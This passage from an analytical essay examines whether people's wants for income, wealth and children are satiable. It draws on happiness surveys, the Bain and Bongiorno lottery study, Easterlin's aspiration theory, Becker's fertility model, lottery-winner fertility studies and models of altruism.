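
There is another possibility, which Easterlin and O'Connor's own analogy brings out. They observe that Indians would probably call a man of 5 feet 9 inches tall and Americans wouldn't, because Americans are taller on average. But the man is the same height in both countries. In the same way, a woman whose life has greatly improved might still call it a 7 because her idea of a 10 has improved as well. A flat trend could mean that she feels no better than before, or that she feels much better and is using a stricter scale. (How people's material aspirations rise with income belongs to the next section.)

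### What a scale with a top can show

All of these surveys have a highest possible answer. In Kahneman and Deaton's data, Americans averaged 6.76 on the ladder, and each doubling of income added about 0.32. At that rate, the average would reach 10 after about ten doublings, when incomes were roughly a thousand times higher. The logarithmic pattern has to break down by then, even if people's lives keep getting better, because the scale ends at 10. It would probably break down earlier, since the people who rate their lives highest would reach 10 first.

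So a flat line near the top of a scale is poor evidence of a ceiling on wellbeing. A line that is still rising is more informative because it shows that any ceiling lies above the level of the people surveyed. The 2024 results from wealthy samples are therefore more informative than a plateau would have been.

A rising line doesn't rule out a ceiling, though. At η = 1.05, wellbeing has a ceiling, but the last of the four doublings between $15,000 and $250,000 would still add 90% as much as the first. All four doublings together move the median person's mood by about 5 points out of 100, so this curve would differ from a true logarithm by around a tenth of a point per doubling. No survey is likely to detect that.

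### Satisfaction and preference

Even if we knew exactly how satisfaction rises with income, we wouldn't know how much people want more income. Kahneman and Deaton warned against reading the plateau they found as evidence that people stop wanting more. Their data compare different people with different stable incomes, and don't imply that someone on $150,000 would be indifferent to a cut to $100,000.

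Killingsworth draws a more hopeful conclusion from his results. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Can money buy happiness for millionaires*, he says that the continuing rise in happiness counts against the worry that "we're not chasing what really makes us happy". The rise does weaken that worry slightly, but people in his 2021 study who equated money with success were less happy on average, even though greater income made more difference to their mood. They may strongly want money for reasons unrelated to how it makes them feel.

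People also want things that make them less satisfied. In the Gallup data, having children at home was associated with more stress, sadness and worry, and a slightly lower place on the ladder, but many parents would have the children anyway.

Reported satisfaction differs most from how well people's preferences are met when those preferences concern other people. Someone may strongly want as many people as possible to live happy lives. If a million more such lives began without her knowing, her preference would be better met, but her survey answer would stay the same.

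## How much wealth do people want, and who wants it without limit?

Satisfaction scores don't measure how much money people want, so Bain and Bongiorno (2022) asked people directly. In *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, they surveyed 7,860 people in 42 samples from 33 countries on six continents. They asked each person to imagine their "absolutely ideal life", however unrealistic, and to think about how much money they would want in it.

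Each person then chose one of eight imaginary lotteries to enter. The smallest prize was $10,000 and each prize was ten times the one before, up to $100 billion. Bain (2022), in *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?*, explains that he and Bongiorno used a lottery because people might otherwise think about what getting rich would take, such as long hours, risky investments or crime, and ask for less. They told everyone that the odds were the same in every lottery, so nobody had a reason to choose a smaller prize for better odds.

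In 86% of countries, most people chose $10 million or less. This is probably a percentage of the 42 samples rather than the 33 countries, since 36 out of 42 is 86% and no whole number out of 33 is. In India and Russia, most people chose $1 million or less. Between 8% and 39% of people in each country chose $100 billion. Reynolds (2022), in *Most of us don't have a desire for unlimited wealth*, describes two peaks in the answers. Many people chose $1 million or $10 million, very few chose $1 billion, and a substantial group chose $100 billion.

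People who wanted the maximum tended to be young city-dwellers who valued power, success and independence. Gender, education, social class, political views and national wealth made no meaningful difference. The maximum was more popular in countries where people accept inequality and put the group before the individual. In Indonesia, which has both traits, 39% chose it, compared with under 20% in Britain. But China also has both traits, and only 8% chose it there. The country samples averaged under 200 people, so the percentage for any one country could easily be wrong by six points.

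Ten million dollars is a limited but large sum. The news site Quartz reports the study's calculation that $1 million gives a 38-year-old who lives to 78 $25,000 a year. By the same arithmetic, $10 million gives $250,000 a year. Providing that for eight billion people would take about $2,000 trillion a year, nearly twenty times what the world economy now produces. Output would reach that level in fewer than five doublings.

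### Why turn down the bigger prize?

The answers are strange if we take them literally. The odds were equal and the tickets were free, so someone who chose $10 million over $100 billion turned down $99.99 billion that she could have given away or left in the bank. Diminishing returns can't explain this, because even a person whose utility approaches a ceiling gains a little from every extra dollar, so she should choose the largest prize. Economists usually assume that everybody would. Claassen (2009), in *Scarcity*, describes this assumption, the axiom of non-satiation, as the claim that every consumer prefers more of any available bundle of goods to less.

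Some of the people who chose less may have thought that a vast fortune would make their lives worse, by attracting kidnappers or spoiling their children. Others may have been embarrassed to ask for so much. Many probably answered the simpler question of how much money would be plenty. If so, their answers show roughly where they expect extra money to stop mattering much. That is useful evidence of satiable preferences, but doesn't show that extra money would be worth nothing to them.

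The opposite mistake is possible with people who chose $100 billion. Someone who would be 99% satisfied with $10 million, and sees no harm in having more, would choose the top prize, and Bain and Bongiorno would count her among those with unlimited wants. The 8% to 39% who chose it therefore probably include many people whose preferences are satiable in the sense used here. A question that made people give something up for the larger prize would separate them from the others. For example, someone who would give up a certain $10 million for a 1% chance of $100 billion places a high value on wealth far beyond $10 million.

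The answers also fit badly with the utility curves that economists have estimated. Suppose that a woman living on $10,000 a year says that $250,000 a year would give her an ideal life. If η is 1.26, as Layard and colleagues estimate, that income would take her only 57% of the way from her present utility to its upper limit. Either her utility levels off much faster than that estimate implies, or the life she calls ideal could still be much better.

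People may give moderate answers to any question about ideals. Hornsey, Bain and colleagues, in *How much is enough in a perfect world?*, had earlier asked people in several countries how much happiness, pleasure, freedom, health, intelligence and long life they would ideally have. The answers were again modest, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Around the World, People Have Surprisingly Modest Notions of the Ideal Life*. Someone who asks for less than perfect health probably still thinks perfect health would be better. Moderate answers about money are therefore weaker evidence that people would want no more than they ask for.

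The list of prizes may also have influenced the answers. Someone who wanted $30 million had to choose $10 million or $100 million. The two most popular prizes were third and fourth on a list of eight, and undecided people often choose options near the middle. But this tendency can't explain the second peak at the top.

Respondents also decided for themselves whether an ideal life included helping others. Those who chose the top prize were more likely to say that they would use the money to tackle social problems, although most still planned to spend it on themselves. But when they ranked their values, they placed other people's welfare no higher than everyone else did, and Reynolds reports that they placed their own interests higher. The rankings are probably better evidence of their motives, because promising to spend an imaginary $100 billion on others requires no sacrifice.

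An older survey suggests that most people think about their own households when they imagine an ideal life. In the early 1960s, the social psychologist Hadley Cantril asked people in 14 countries to describe the best possible life for themselves. Easterlin's *Income and Happiness* (2001) reports that about three-quarters mentioned their material circumstances and half mentioned their families, but fewer than one in twenty mentioned wider matters such as war, freedom or equality. The lottery answers are therefore mainly evidence about what people want for themselves.

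### Do wants grow as fast as incomes?

Almost none of the people who chose $10 million had ever had that much. Easterlin argues that people's material aspirations grow roughly in proportion to their incomes, so they never get much closer to having what they want. He compares this to a game of ring toss in which players choose how far from the peg to stand and tend to move back as they get better.

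In his theory, young people from rich and poor backgrounds start adult life wanting about the same things. Those who earn more can buy more of them, so they are happier. As everyone's income rises over the years, everyone's aspirations rise too, and nobody's happiness changes much. People judge a future pay rise by what they want now, so they expect it to make them happier than it will.

In a 1976 survey of American high-school seniors, those who planned to go to college and those who didn't each rated an average of 4.5 out of 12 expensive goods, such as a house or a good stereo, as quite or extremely important. This suggests that the two groups start out with similar aspirations. To see how aspirations change, Easterlin compared the same generation's answers in 1978 and 1994 to polls that asked adults which of ten similar goods belonged to "the life you'd like to have", and which they already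 owned.

| Born | Years of schooling | Extra goods wanted by 1994 | Extra goods owned by 1994 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–64 | more than 12 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 1950–64 | 12 or fewer | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 1935–49 | more than 12 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 1935–49 | 12 or fewer | 0.9 | 0.4 |

Possessions grew slightly faster than wants in the younger generation, but more slowly than wants in the older one. Overall, the gap between the two hardly closed, as the theory predicts. But the evidence that rising incomes caused the extra wants is weak. By 1994, the correlation between a person's income and the number of goods they wanted was 0.08 in the younger generation and 0.14 in the older one, so income accounted for at most 2% of the differences in how many goods people wanted. Wants may also have grown for everybody between 1978 and 1994 because the goods became cheaper or more common.

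Easterlin gives stronger evidence for his view in a footnote. Between 1950 and 1986, the income that Americans considered necessary to get along rose in proportion to their actual average income. Some of that rise could reflect real needs, because a family that managed without a car in 1950 might have needed one to get to work in 1986.

Bain and Bongiorno (2024), in *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, reanalysed the same series of American polls, using all 11,865 respondents over 16 years. About a third had no unfulfilled wants, and people with higher incomes had fewer on average. In *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, a guest essay for the British research centre CUSP, Bain adds that only about half of the respondents said they wanted a lot of money or a job that paid much more than average. That share rose between the 1970s and the 1990s. He also accuses Easterlin of selecting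 age groups and years without a clear reason, using education in place of income, and treating some statistically insignificant results as real.

The reanalysis is good evidence that not everybody always wants more goods, but it doesn't refute Easterlin's main claim, that the same people want more as they grow richer. A comparison of rich and poor people can't test that. His theory also predicts that richer people have fewer unfulfilled wants than poorer people at any one time, which is how he explains why they are happier. Bain dates the polls to 1975–1991, which would leave out the 1994 poll that Easterlin's 2001 figures depend on.

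Bain says that economics journals have resisted publishing the reanalysis. Some reviewers objected that a list of ten goods can't include everything people want, so a family that owns all ten may still want a boat. Bain replies that economists accepted Easterlin's conclusions from the same list, and that the broader questions about money don't have this problem. He is right that the reviewers were inconsistent, but a list of ten goods is poor evidence for either the claim that wants stop growing or the claim that they never do. The questions about money are better, although someone on $200,000 a year may not want "a lot of money" because she already has it.

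Reviewers also argued that insatiability is a founding principle of economics, so only very strong evidence could overturn it. Bain answers that he has repeatedly asked them for evidence in its favour and received none. One journal's editor told him that "the number of economists seriously believing in literal non-satiation is very, very small". Bain concludes that textbook authors are misleading their students. A kinder interpretation is that economists assume people prefer more to less within the range of budgets they study, and take no position on sums as large as $100 billion.

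This is only Bain's account of his own paper's rejection. The paper is still a preprint, and he doesn't name the editors and reviewers or quote their arguments at length.

### Do the rich want more than everyone else?

Bain and Bongiorno found that social class made no difference to how much money people wanted, but other psychologists have found that it does. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Zhechen Wang, Jolanda Jetten and Niklas Steffens describe asking more than 1,000 Americans whether they agreed with statements such as "I want to have lots of money". People with higher incomes agreed more strongly. The same pattern appeared in their survey of over 150,000 people in 78 countries and regions. The results may differ because "lots of money" probably means more to a surgeon than to a cleaner, while $10 million is the same sum for both.

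People who love money are more likely to become rich, so the pattern doesn't show that wealth makes people want more of it. To test this, Wang and his co-authors invited people to start a new life in an imaginary society called Bimboola. They randomly assigned some people to a wealthy group, who chose among mansions, sports cars and luxury holidays, and others to a poorer group, who chose among shabby houses and old cars. The wealthy group then reported a stronger desire for wealth and were more likely to say that their wealth defined who they were. Imaginary wealth is a poor substitute for real wealth, however, and people may have been playing the part they were given.

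Real millionaires give similar answers. In *The Amount and Source of Millionaires' Wealth (Moderately) Predicts Their Happiness*, Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues asked more than 2,000 people worth at least $1 million to rate their happiness from 1 to 10 and say how much more money they would need to reach 10. HotAir's *The reason many ultrarich people aren't satisfied with their wealth* (2018) quotes one of the researchers, Norton, as saying that people at every level of wealth wanted "two or three times as much".

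If that is accurate, someone with $1 million thinks $3 million would be enough, and someone with $3 million thinks $9 million would be. Each wants a limited amount, but people at every level of wealth want more. Easterlin's theory predicts this pattern, but we would also see it if the people who reach $3 million are mostly those who always wanted more. A survey taken at one time can't distinguish the two explanations. The magazine Money reports that millionaires with at least $8 million were happier than those with less, so their belief that more money would help has some basis.

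### Why do the rich save so much?

Rich people say they want more, and they also save a much larger share of their income. The economists Karen Dynan, Jonathan Skinner and Stephen Zeldes found that saving rates among American households rose from under 5% of income in the poorest fifth to over 40% in the richest twentieth.

Saving by the rich is weaker evidence of insatiable wants than it seems. A widow with $50 million who spends $1 million a year will save most of her investment income even if she has everything she wants. Her saving suggests that her desire for consumption is satiated. A founder who keeps working 80-hour weeks after making his first billion is better evidence, since he gives up free time to get more wealth.

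The economist Christopher Carroll argued that the rich can't be saving only to spend later, because many never run their fortunes down. Leaving money to children can't fully explain their saving either, since rich people without children also keep saving. He proposed that people want wealth for itself, or for something that comes with holding it, such as power, and that this desire weakens more slowly than the desire to consume as they get richer.

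In a simplified version of his model, a woman's value for spending has an η of 2 and her value for holding wealth has an η of 1. She divides a sum of money between the two so that the last dollar is worth the same in each. If she spends c and keeps w, both in units of $100,000, the last unit she spends is worth 1/c² and the last unit she keeps is worth 1/w, so the amount she keeps is the square of the amount she spends.

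| Total | She spends | She keeps | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | 50% |
| $11 million | $1 million | $10 million | 91% |
| $1.01 billion | $10 million | $1 billion | 99% |

Her desire for consumption is limited and nearly met by the last row, but her desire for wealth is unlimited. Studies of the benefits of consumption would find that she is nearly satiated, while studies of her behaviour would find that she isn't.

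The model doesn't explain why anyone would want wealth they never spend. Donnelly and colleagues found that millionaires who had earned their money were happier than those who had inherited it, so some of the appeal may come from making the money. People may also want a fortune because it puts them ahead of others.

### Wanting more than other people

In a 1930 essay, the economist John Maynard Keynes divided human needs into two kinds. We feel absolute needs, such as the need for food, whatever other people have. We feel relative needs only because meeting them would put us above others. Keynes thought that growing wealth could soon satisfy the absolute needs, and that people would then turn to other things. He thought the relative needs might be insatiable, because they rise with the general standard of living.

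Keynes predicted that by 2030 people in rich countries would be four to eight times better off and would work about 15 hours a week. Their incomes have grown about that much, but they still work far longer than he predicted. Relative needs are one explanation. *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren* (2019), a modern essay that shares Keynes's title, offers two others: people get used to what they have, as addicts do, and people who devote their lives to consumption may realize only on their deathbeds that it was a mistake.

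Sara Solnick and David Hemenway tried to measure relative needs in a survey published in 1998. They asked students and staff at Harvard's school of public health to choose between two worlds with the same prices. In one, you earn $50,000 a year and everyone else earns $25,000. In the other, you earn $100,000 and everyone else earns $200,000. About half chose to earn $50,000.

We can work out roughly how much these people care about relative income. The person who chooses $50,000 halves her own income but goes from having half as much as others to having twice as much, so her relative income doubles twice. Since about half the respondents chose each world, the typical respondent must value one doubling of relative income about half as much as one doubling of her own income. If we count a doubling of her own income as 1 point, leaving aside any change in relative income, she gains about 1.5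 points when her income alone doubles, because her relative income doubles too. If everyone's income doubles, she gains 1 point, or about two-thirds as much.

Easterlin and O'Connor's estimates of the effect of economic growth on satisfaction, discussed in the previous section, imply a figure of between a fifth and a half. So positional wants of this strength could explain a good part of the gap between the effects of growth and of a private pay rise, but not all of it. The estimate of positional wants rests on a hypothetical choice made by a small group at one university. Despite the instructions about prices, some of them may have assumed that richer neighbours would outbid them for houses, in which case they cared about the house rather than the ranking.

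Income inequality also seems to affect how much people want. *Restless in an Unequal World* (Wang, Jetten and Steffens, 2022) reports experiments with 321 and 596 people in which greater inequality increased the desire for wealth and status. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to social comparison. HotAir's article gives the example of a family that makes $50 million, moves to a neighbourhood where everyone has at least that much, and feels less rich than it did when it compared itself with its old neighbours.

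Abundance can't satisfy the desire to be richer than others, because extra wealth for everyone leaves the ranking as it was. Nor can it satisfy everyone who wants a larger share of the total, because shares always add up to 100%.

It is therefore doubtful that a positional want is a want for resources. The person who chose $50,000 in Solnick and Hemenway's survey preferred a world with less money for everyone, including herself. She could get ahead by making other people poorer, which uses no extra resources and may destroy some. She probably also wants the things that money buys, so growth that left her position unchanged would still do her some good. But someone who cared only about position would gain nothing from such growth and so would be indifferent to scale, even though they would seem insatiable to anyone watching them compete.

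People could still satisfy some positional wants by competing at different things. A town can have a best baker, runner and singer, and each may be content. That approach doesn't help someone who wants to be the richest person in the world.

The top prize in Bain and Bongiorno's lottery, $100 billion, would have made the winner the richest person in the world when they ran the study, so some of the people who chose it may have wanted the position more than the money. By the time the results came out in June 2022, the world's richest person had more than $200 billion, according to Bath Spa University's *Who wants to be a billionaire?* (2022). Becoming the richest would then have taken more than twice the top prize.

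## Does falling fertility show that people do not want more descendants?

Someone who has all the money she wants for herself might still want a bigger family, and having children is the only way most people can add to the number of human beings. A couple on two average Swedish salaries could feed, clothe and house six children in more comfort than most families in 1850 could give to one, but hardly any couples have that many. There is some evidence that people's desire for descendants is satiable, but almost none that they don't much care whether humanity is large.

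### Fertility in rich and poor countries

Demographers usually measure fertility by the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have if, at each age, she had children at the rate women of that age do now. A population with low mortality needs a rate of about 2.1 to replace itself without migration. INED's *All countries*, a table from the French institute for demographic studies, gives the UN's projected rates as 2.23 for the world, 3.89 in Africa, 1.87 in Asia, 1.77 in Latin America, 1.60 in Northern America and 1.41 in Europe.

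The UN's estimate of world fertility may be too high. Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time* reports that the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick adjusted it for recent birth registrations and got at most 2.19 births per woman for 2026. They put the world replacement rate at about 2.20, since more girls die young in some countries. They acknowledge that the difference is well within the margin of error.

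People in rich countries had small families first. In 1970, women in almost every country with an income below $1,000 per person had more than five children, while women in most countries above $20,000 had fewer than three. The gap has since shrunk. St. Louis Fed's *Declining Fertility Rates across the World* (2026) ranks countries by their income in 1960 and compares the poorest fifth with the richest fifth. The difference was about three children per woman in 1960 and less than one in 2023. (Countries that were poor in 1960 and have grown rich since still count as poor here, which may exaggerate the narrowing.)

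Some middle-income countries now have fewer births per woman than most rich ones. In 2025 the rate was 1.51 in Mexico, 1.35 in Iran, 1.01 in Colombia and 0.87 in Thailand. Far richer Singapore also had a rate of 0.87. If wealth made people content with fewer children, Thailand's rate should have been higher than Singapore's. In a 2026 report on the same research, the Chinese outlet Red Star News adds the economists' guess that very rich countries may end up with the highest fertility in the world, though still below replacement.

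The tendency of richer people to have fewer children has also weakened within rich countries. *The Economics of Fertility*, a survey by Doepke, Hannusch and colleagues (2022), shows that American couples with higher incomes had fewer children in every generation born between 1828 and 1948, but that this relationship weakened over time. In 1980, the more schooling American women had, the fewer children they had. By 2010, women with postgraduate degrees were having more children than women with only a bachelor's degree. France and Germany have a similar upturn among the most educated, but Italy and Spain don't.

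### The rebound that didn't last

For a while it looked as if very rich countries might return to larger families. *Advances in development reverse fertility declines* (Myrskylä, Kohler and Billari, 2009) compared fertility with the Human Development Index, a UN score from 0 to 1 that combines life expectancy, schooling and income. Fertility fell as the score rose to about 0.86, but above that, higher scores went with slightly higher fertility. The demographers didn't expect fertility to return to replacement level, according to National Geographic's *Fertility rates climb back up in the most developed countries*. Their follow-up, *High development and fertility* (2011), linked the upturn to gender equality and to women having children later.

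The total fertility rate can mislead when women have children later. If women postpone having children from 25 to 30, the rate drops while they postpone and recovers afterwards, even if every woman ends up with two children. Other demographers found that most of the upturn disappeared after they corrected for this. Another pair found that northern and western Europe were richer and had higher fertility than the south and east, but within each half, people in richer places had no more children than people in poorer ones.

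Data from after 2010 further weakened the claim that fertility rebounds at high levels of development. Gaddy (2021), in *A decade of TFR declines suggests no relationship between development and sub-replacement fertility rebounds*, followed 40 countries from the year each reached 0.8 on a revised version of the Human Development Index. A 0.05 rise in the score, which took the United States about 23 years, was associated with a change in fertility of −0.03 children per woman, and the confidence interval included zero. Among the 27 countries that reached 0.8 by 2000, average fertility rose by 0.11 over the next decade and then fell by 0.16 by 2018. The fall remains after correcting for the postponement of births.

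Myrskylä himself has helped to revise the claim. *Rethinking Fertility Trends in Developed Countries* (Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research, 2025) describes his work with Henrik-Alexander Schubert and others on American states between 1969 and 2020. The most developed states had a modest upturn in fertility until 2010, but fertility has since fallen in all states, whatever their level of development.

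In countries that were already rich, fertility has both risen and fallen with further development, so it would be rash to infer a fixed attitude toward having descendants from any one trend. We also need to know what people give up when they have another child.

### Why richer parents may have fewer children

In 1960, the economist Gary Becker proposed an explanation for falling fertility that doesn't require any change in how much people want children. Parents care about how many children they have and about what economists call the children's "quality" (their education, health and prospects). Money spent on one is not available for the other, and a parent with six children who decides to pay for better schooling has to pay six times.

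Doepke and colleagues give a simple version. A parent's utility is

log c + δ log n + δγ log(θ + e)

where c is her own consumption, n is the number of children and e is the schooling she buys for each. The weight δ (delta) is how much she cares about children, θ (theta) is the skill a child has without any schooling, and γ (gamma) is how much schooling pays off. She earns a wage w if she works all the time, but each child takes up a fraction φ (phi) of her working time. Schooling costs p per unit. If she chooses the best combination she can afford, the number of children is

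n = [δ/(1+δ)] × (1−γ) / (φ − pθ/w)

As w rises, pθ/w shrinks, the bottom of the fraction grows and n falls.

For example, suppose she cares enough about children to devote a quarter of her potential income to them, each child takes a sixteenth of her working time, γ is 0.5, and the skills a child has without schooling would cost $625 a year to teach.

| Potential income | Spent on children | Time cost per child | Schooling per child | Children |
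|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $5,000 | $1,250 | $0 | 4.0 |
| $40,000 | $10,000 | $2,500 | $1,250 | 2.7 |
| $100,000 | $25,000 | $6,250 | $5,000 | 2.2 |
| $200,000 | $50,000 | $12,500 | $11,250 | 2.1 |

All four parents have the same preferences and give up the same share of their income for their children. The richest has about half as many children as the poorest because each child costs her nineteen times as much. She loses her wage when she stays at home, so children become more expensive as she earns more, and she also chooses to spend far more on each child's schooling. Her utility depends on the logarithm of the number of children, so it has no ceiling and she would always gain from another child. Someone who looked only at family size would wrongly conclude that she was closer to satisfied than the poorest parent.

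If the woman earning $40,000 gets a raise of $10,000 a year, she has 2.5 children instead of 2.7. If she inherits an extra $10,000 a year instead, she has 3.3, because she is richer but her time costs no more than before.

The effect also depends on whose wage rises. In a second version of the model, the mother does all the childcare, schooling is left out, and the number of children is proportional to 1 + (husband's wage ÷ wife's wage). In this version, a wife who earns half as much as her husband has 1.5 times as many children as she would if they earned the same. The couple has more children if only his wage rises and fewer if only hers does.

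Becker's explanation has limits. Teachers' wages tend to rise along with everyone else's, and if p and w rise together, the first formula gives the same number of children as before. Growth then lowers fertility only if the return to schooling also rises. Doepke and colleagues report that researchers no longer find the trade-off between the number and quality of children in data from rich countries, where hardly any children work and most stay in school. The cost of a mother's time also matters less where she can use a nursery or the father shares the childcare.

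### What happens when people get money for nothing

The model implies that we should look at people whose wealth rises while their wages don't, and lottery winners are the cleanest case. In *Fortunate Families?*, Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2026) followed Swedes aged 18 to 44 who had taken part in three kinds of lottery, including savings accounts that enter their owners in prize draws. They compared only people who had the same chance of winning each prize, so luck alone decided who got more. They then used government registers to count the children each person had over the next ten years, with almost nobody missing from about 88,000 observations.

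A prize of a million kronor (about $140,000, or five to six years of a typical Swede's disposable income) led winners to have 0.033 more children within ten years, compared with an average of 0.39. For men the increase was 0.056, or 14%. The estimated effect for women was positive but too small to distinguish from zero, although the data can't rule out that the true effect is the same for both sexes.

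So extra wealth probably makes people have more children, but not many. A prize of a million kronor, spread over 20 years at 2% interest, adds roughly a third of a typical income each year, so Becker's model in the form above would predict about a third more children. The winners had about 8% more children in the following decade, but they already had 1.2 on average, so their final family size rose by closer to 2%. At that rate, it would take over $4 million in prizes to produce one extra child.

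Most other lotteries show smaller effects. Cesarini and colleagues combined their estimate with one from Taiwan and one from the United States, and got about 0.01 extra children within five years for every $100,000 won. The American estimate alone was practically zero. The exception is an 1832 land lottery in Georgia. Winners got plots worth about five years of a labourer's wages, similar to a million kronor in modern Sweden, and had 0.18 more children than losers. That is more than five times the Swedish effect, though the researchers followed the Georgians for longer.

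House prices provide another test, since a rise makes homeowners richer without changing their pay. Lovenheim and Mumford (2013), in *Do Family Wealth Shocks Affect Fertility Choices?*, found that a $100,000 gain in home value raised an American family's chance of having a child by 16 to 18%, while renters in the same cities showed no effect. The Swedish lottery effect over five years was slightly smaller, at 14% for $140,000. Rising house prices often come with a booming local economy, so the lottery results are more trustworthy.

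Changes in earnings fit the model better than the small lottery effects do. Cesarini and colleagues reviewed 20 studies of income changes that people hadn't chosen, many of them caused by job losses. Most found that men have more children when they earn more. Many found that women have fewer, which makes sense if higher pay means they lose more income by taking time off work to raise children.

I think the lottery results partly show that the men who won already had nearly all the children they wanted, but they are weaker evidence of this for the women.

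A windfall removes the financial obstacle to having children, but not obstacles such as age, the lack of a partner or limited time. The effect on fertility was largest among people who were single and childless when they won, and Cesarini and colleagues calculate that extra years of marriage account for 20 to 40% of the effect on men. But winners can free up time by hiring a nanny or stopping work, and few had the large family that an unlimited desire for children would suggest. This is decent evidence that couples who already have children do not strongly want more.

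Governments have had similar disappointments. Singapore committed nearly S$7 billion to marriage and parenthood incentives for the 2026 financial year, according to IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*. That is more than S$230,000 for each baby born in a year, although much of it presumably goes to families with older children. Fertility still fell from 1.24 to 0.87 births per woman in a decade. Nobody knows how low the rate would be without the money, so IntelliNews is wrong to call Singapore the control group for the theory that people would have more children if they could afford them.

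### Do people have as many children as they want?

People can have fewer children than they want because having a child usually takes two people's agreement. Doepke and Fabian Kindermann studied surveys from eleven rich countries that asked people whether they and their partner each wanted a baby now. Among couples with two or more children, those who disagreed far outnumbered those who both wanted another. When only one partner wanted a baby, the couple seldom had one in the next three years. A man who wants four children and a woman who wants two will probably have two, and birth statistics will not record that he wanted more. Disagreement is more common, and fertility lower, in countries where fathers do little of the childcare.

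Surveys of ideal family size also suggest that people want more children than they have. People in rich countries typically name a little over two as their ideal, well above Europe's current fertility rate of 1.41. The UN Population Fund's 2025 report *The Real Fertility Crisis* described a survey of about 14,000 people in 14 countries, in which about one in ten expected to have fewer children than they wanted. Money was a limit for 39%, with national figures ranging from 19% in Sweden to 58% in South Korea. The low Swedish figure may help explain why lottery prizes made so little difference there.

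Survey answers about ideal family size have the same weakness as answers to Bain and Bongiorno's lottery question about ideal wealth. Someone who says "two" may mean the number she could manage with her job, flat and husband, or the number that seems normal. Still, the typical answer exceeds the number people actually have by less than one child, and nobody has found a large group in rich countries whose ideal is ten.

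The answer might change if children took less of their parents' time. In the second version of Becker's model, halving the time each child takes doubles the number of children. One group of economists argued that washing machines and refrigerators had this kind of effect after the Second World War, helping to cause the baby boom by saving hours of housework. Others found that the spread of appliances and electricity across American counties doesn't predict where births rose. Defenders of the appliance explanation replied that appliances and births both depend on income, which hides the link.

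There is better evidence that fertility depends on whether women can combine a family with a job. In 1980, rich countries where more women worked had lower fertility (a correlation of about −0.5). About ten years later, they had higher fertility (a correlation of about 0.75). Doepke and colleagues attribute the change to public childcare, help from fathers, flexible jobs and tolerance of working mothers. Comparisons between countries can't prove this explanation, but they make it hard to treat a low birth rate as purely a measure of how many children people want.

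### If the wish for children runs in families

People who want large families have more children, and those children may take after them. Collins and Page (2019) make this argument in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely in the foreseeable future*. UN forecasters assume that fertility settles near a long-run average in countries that have completed the shift to small families. Collins and Page instead assume that children partly inherit their parents' fertility. In their model, people from large families make up a growing share of each generation, and average fertility rises again.

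Suppose that 10% of women have three children each, the rest have 1.5, and every daughter has as many children as her mother did. Average fertility starts at 1.65. The ratio of women with large families to the rest doubles each generation, so after three generations, which is less than a century, they are 47% of women and average fertility is about 2.2, back above replacement.

The result depends on how reliably daughters copy their mothers. If half the daughters from large families choose small ones, and nobody switches the other way, the share falls from 10% to 9% in the first generation and keeps falling. Children of religious parents often leave the religion, and an inherited eagerness for children may lead to four births in one century and two in the next. Selection of this kind presumably also operated while fertility in today's rich countries fell from over four births per woman to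 under two, but social change outweighed it. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick found downward fertility trends in 219 of 236 countries and territories, including conservative and liberal societies.

Selection makes it unsafe to assume that small families will be permanent, but it gives little basis for predicting when they will end. If selection did raise fertility, people with different wants would have replaced those living now, so the rise wouldn't show that people today secretly want more children.

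### One's own children and everybody else's

For people's own children, the evidence fits a preference with strongly diminishing returns better than an unlimited one. If a mother valued distant descendants in proportion to their number, she would value her third child as much as her first, since each would be expected to start an equally long line. Most parents who can afford a third child don't have one. The value of their time explains part of this, and Becker's model shows that it could in principle explain all of it, but the small effect of lottery prizes on fertility suggests that it doesn't.

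Wanting a large humanity is different from wanting a large family. A couple who have a fifth child add one person to a world of 8.3 billion and face years of broken sleep and lost earnings. Even someone who wanted trillions of happy people to exist would have little reason to have more children for that purpose, just as someone who wants her country to be well defended doesn't buy a tank. Parents of ten may not care how many other people exist, while a childless woman might care a great deal and might do more about it by paying for vaccines that keep other people's children alive.

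Economists' models of the family don't fill this gap, because the parents in them gain nothing when a stranger has a happy child. In the version above, parents value the number and schooling of their own children directly. In another version, which Becker developed with Robert Barro, they care about how well their children's lives go. To find out whether people value the number of people for its own sake, we have to look at what they do for strangers and what they say when asked how many people there should be.

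## Does concern for others grow with the number helped?

A woman who gives $50 to famine relief may want hungry people to eat, or she may want to be someone who helps. The first motive gives her a reason to give as long as anyone is hungry, but one gift may satisfy the second, however large the famine. Economists call the first motive pure altruism, a concern for the total good that others receive, whoever provides it. They call the second warm glow, the satisfaction people get from their own giving, regardless of the total good done.

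### How donors respond to other people's gifts

The economist James Andreoni put both motives into one model. Andreoni (1990), in *Impure altruism and donations to public goods*, assumed that people are not indifferent between giving money themselves and having somebody else give it. A common version of the model is

U = (1 − α − β) ln x + α ln G + β ln g

where x is what a person spends on herself, G is the total that everyone gives to the cause, and g is her own gift. The weight α (alpha) is how much she cares about the total, and β (beta) is how much she cares about having given.

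Suppose a donor has $1,000, other people have given $50, and she is a pure altruist with α = 0.1 and β = 0. She doesn't mind whose money funds the cause, so she behaves as if she had $1,050 and wanted a tenth of it, $105, to go to the cause. Since others have given $50, she gives $55. If a stranger adds a dollar, she wants the cause to have $105.10 and gives $54.10, 90 cents less than before. If the government instead taxes her a dollar and gives it to the cause, she cuts her gift by the whole dollar, which leaves her and the cause with the same amounts as before the tax. Economists call these reductions in giving crowding out.

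If she feels only warm glow, with α = 0 and β = 0.1, she gives $100 however much others give. A dollar of tax makes her a dollar poorer, so she gives 10 cents less.

Bishop (2018), in *Warm Glow, Good Feelings, and Contingent Valuation*, uses two thought experiments about protecting grizzly bears to separate concern for the bears from warm glow. In one, a woman cannot give, but a stranger gives exactly what she would have given. If this makes her better off, she cares about the bears. In the other, she gives, but a stranger withdraws the same amount, so the bears gain nothing. If she is still glad that she gave, she feels warm glow.

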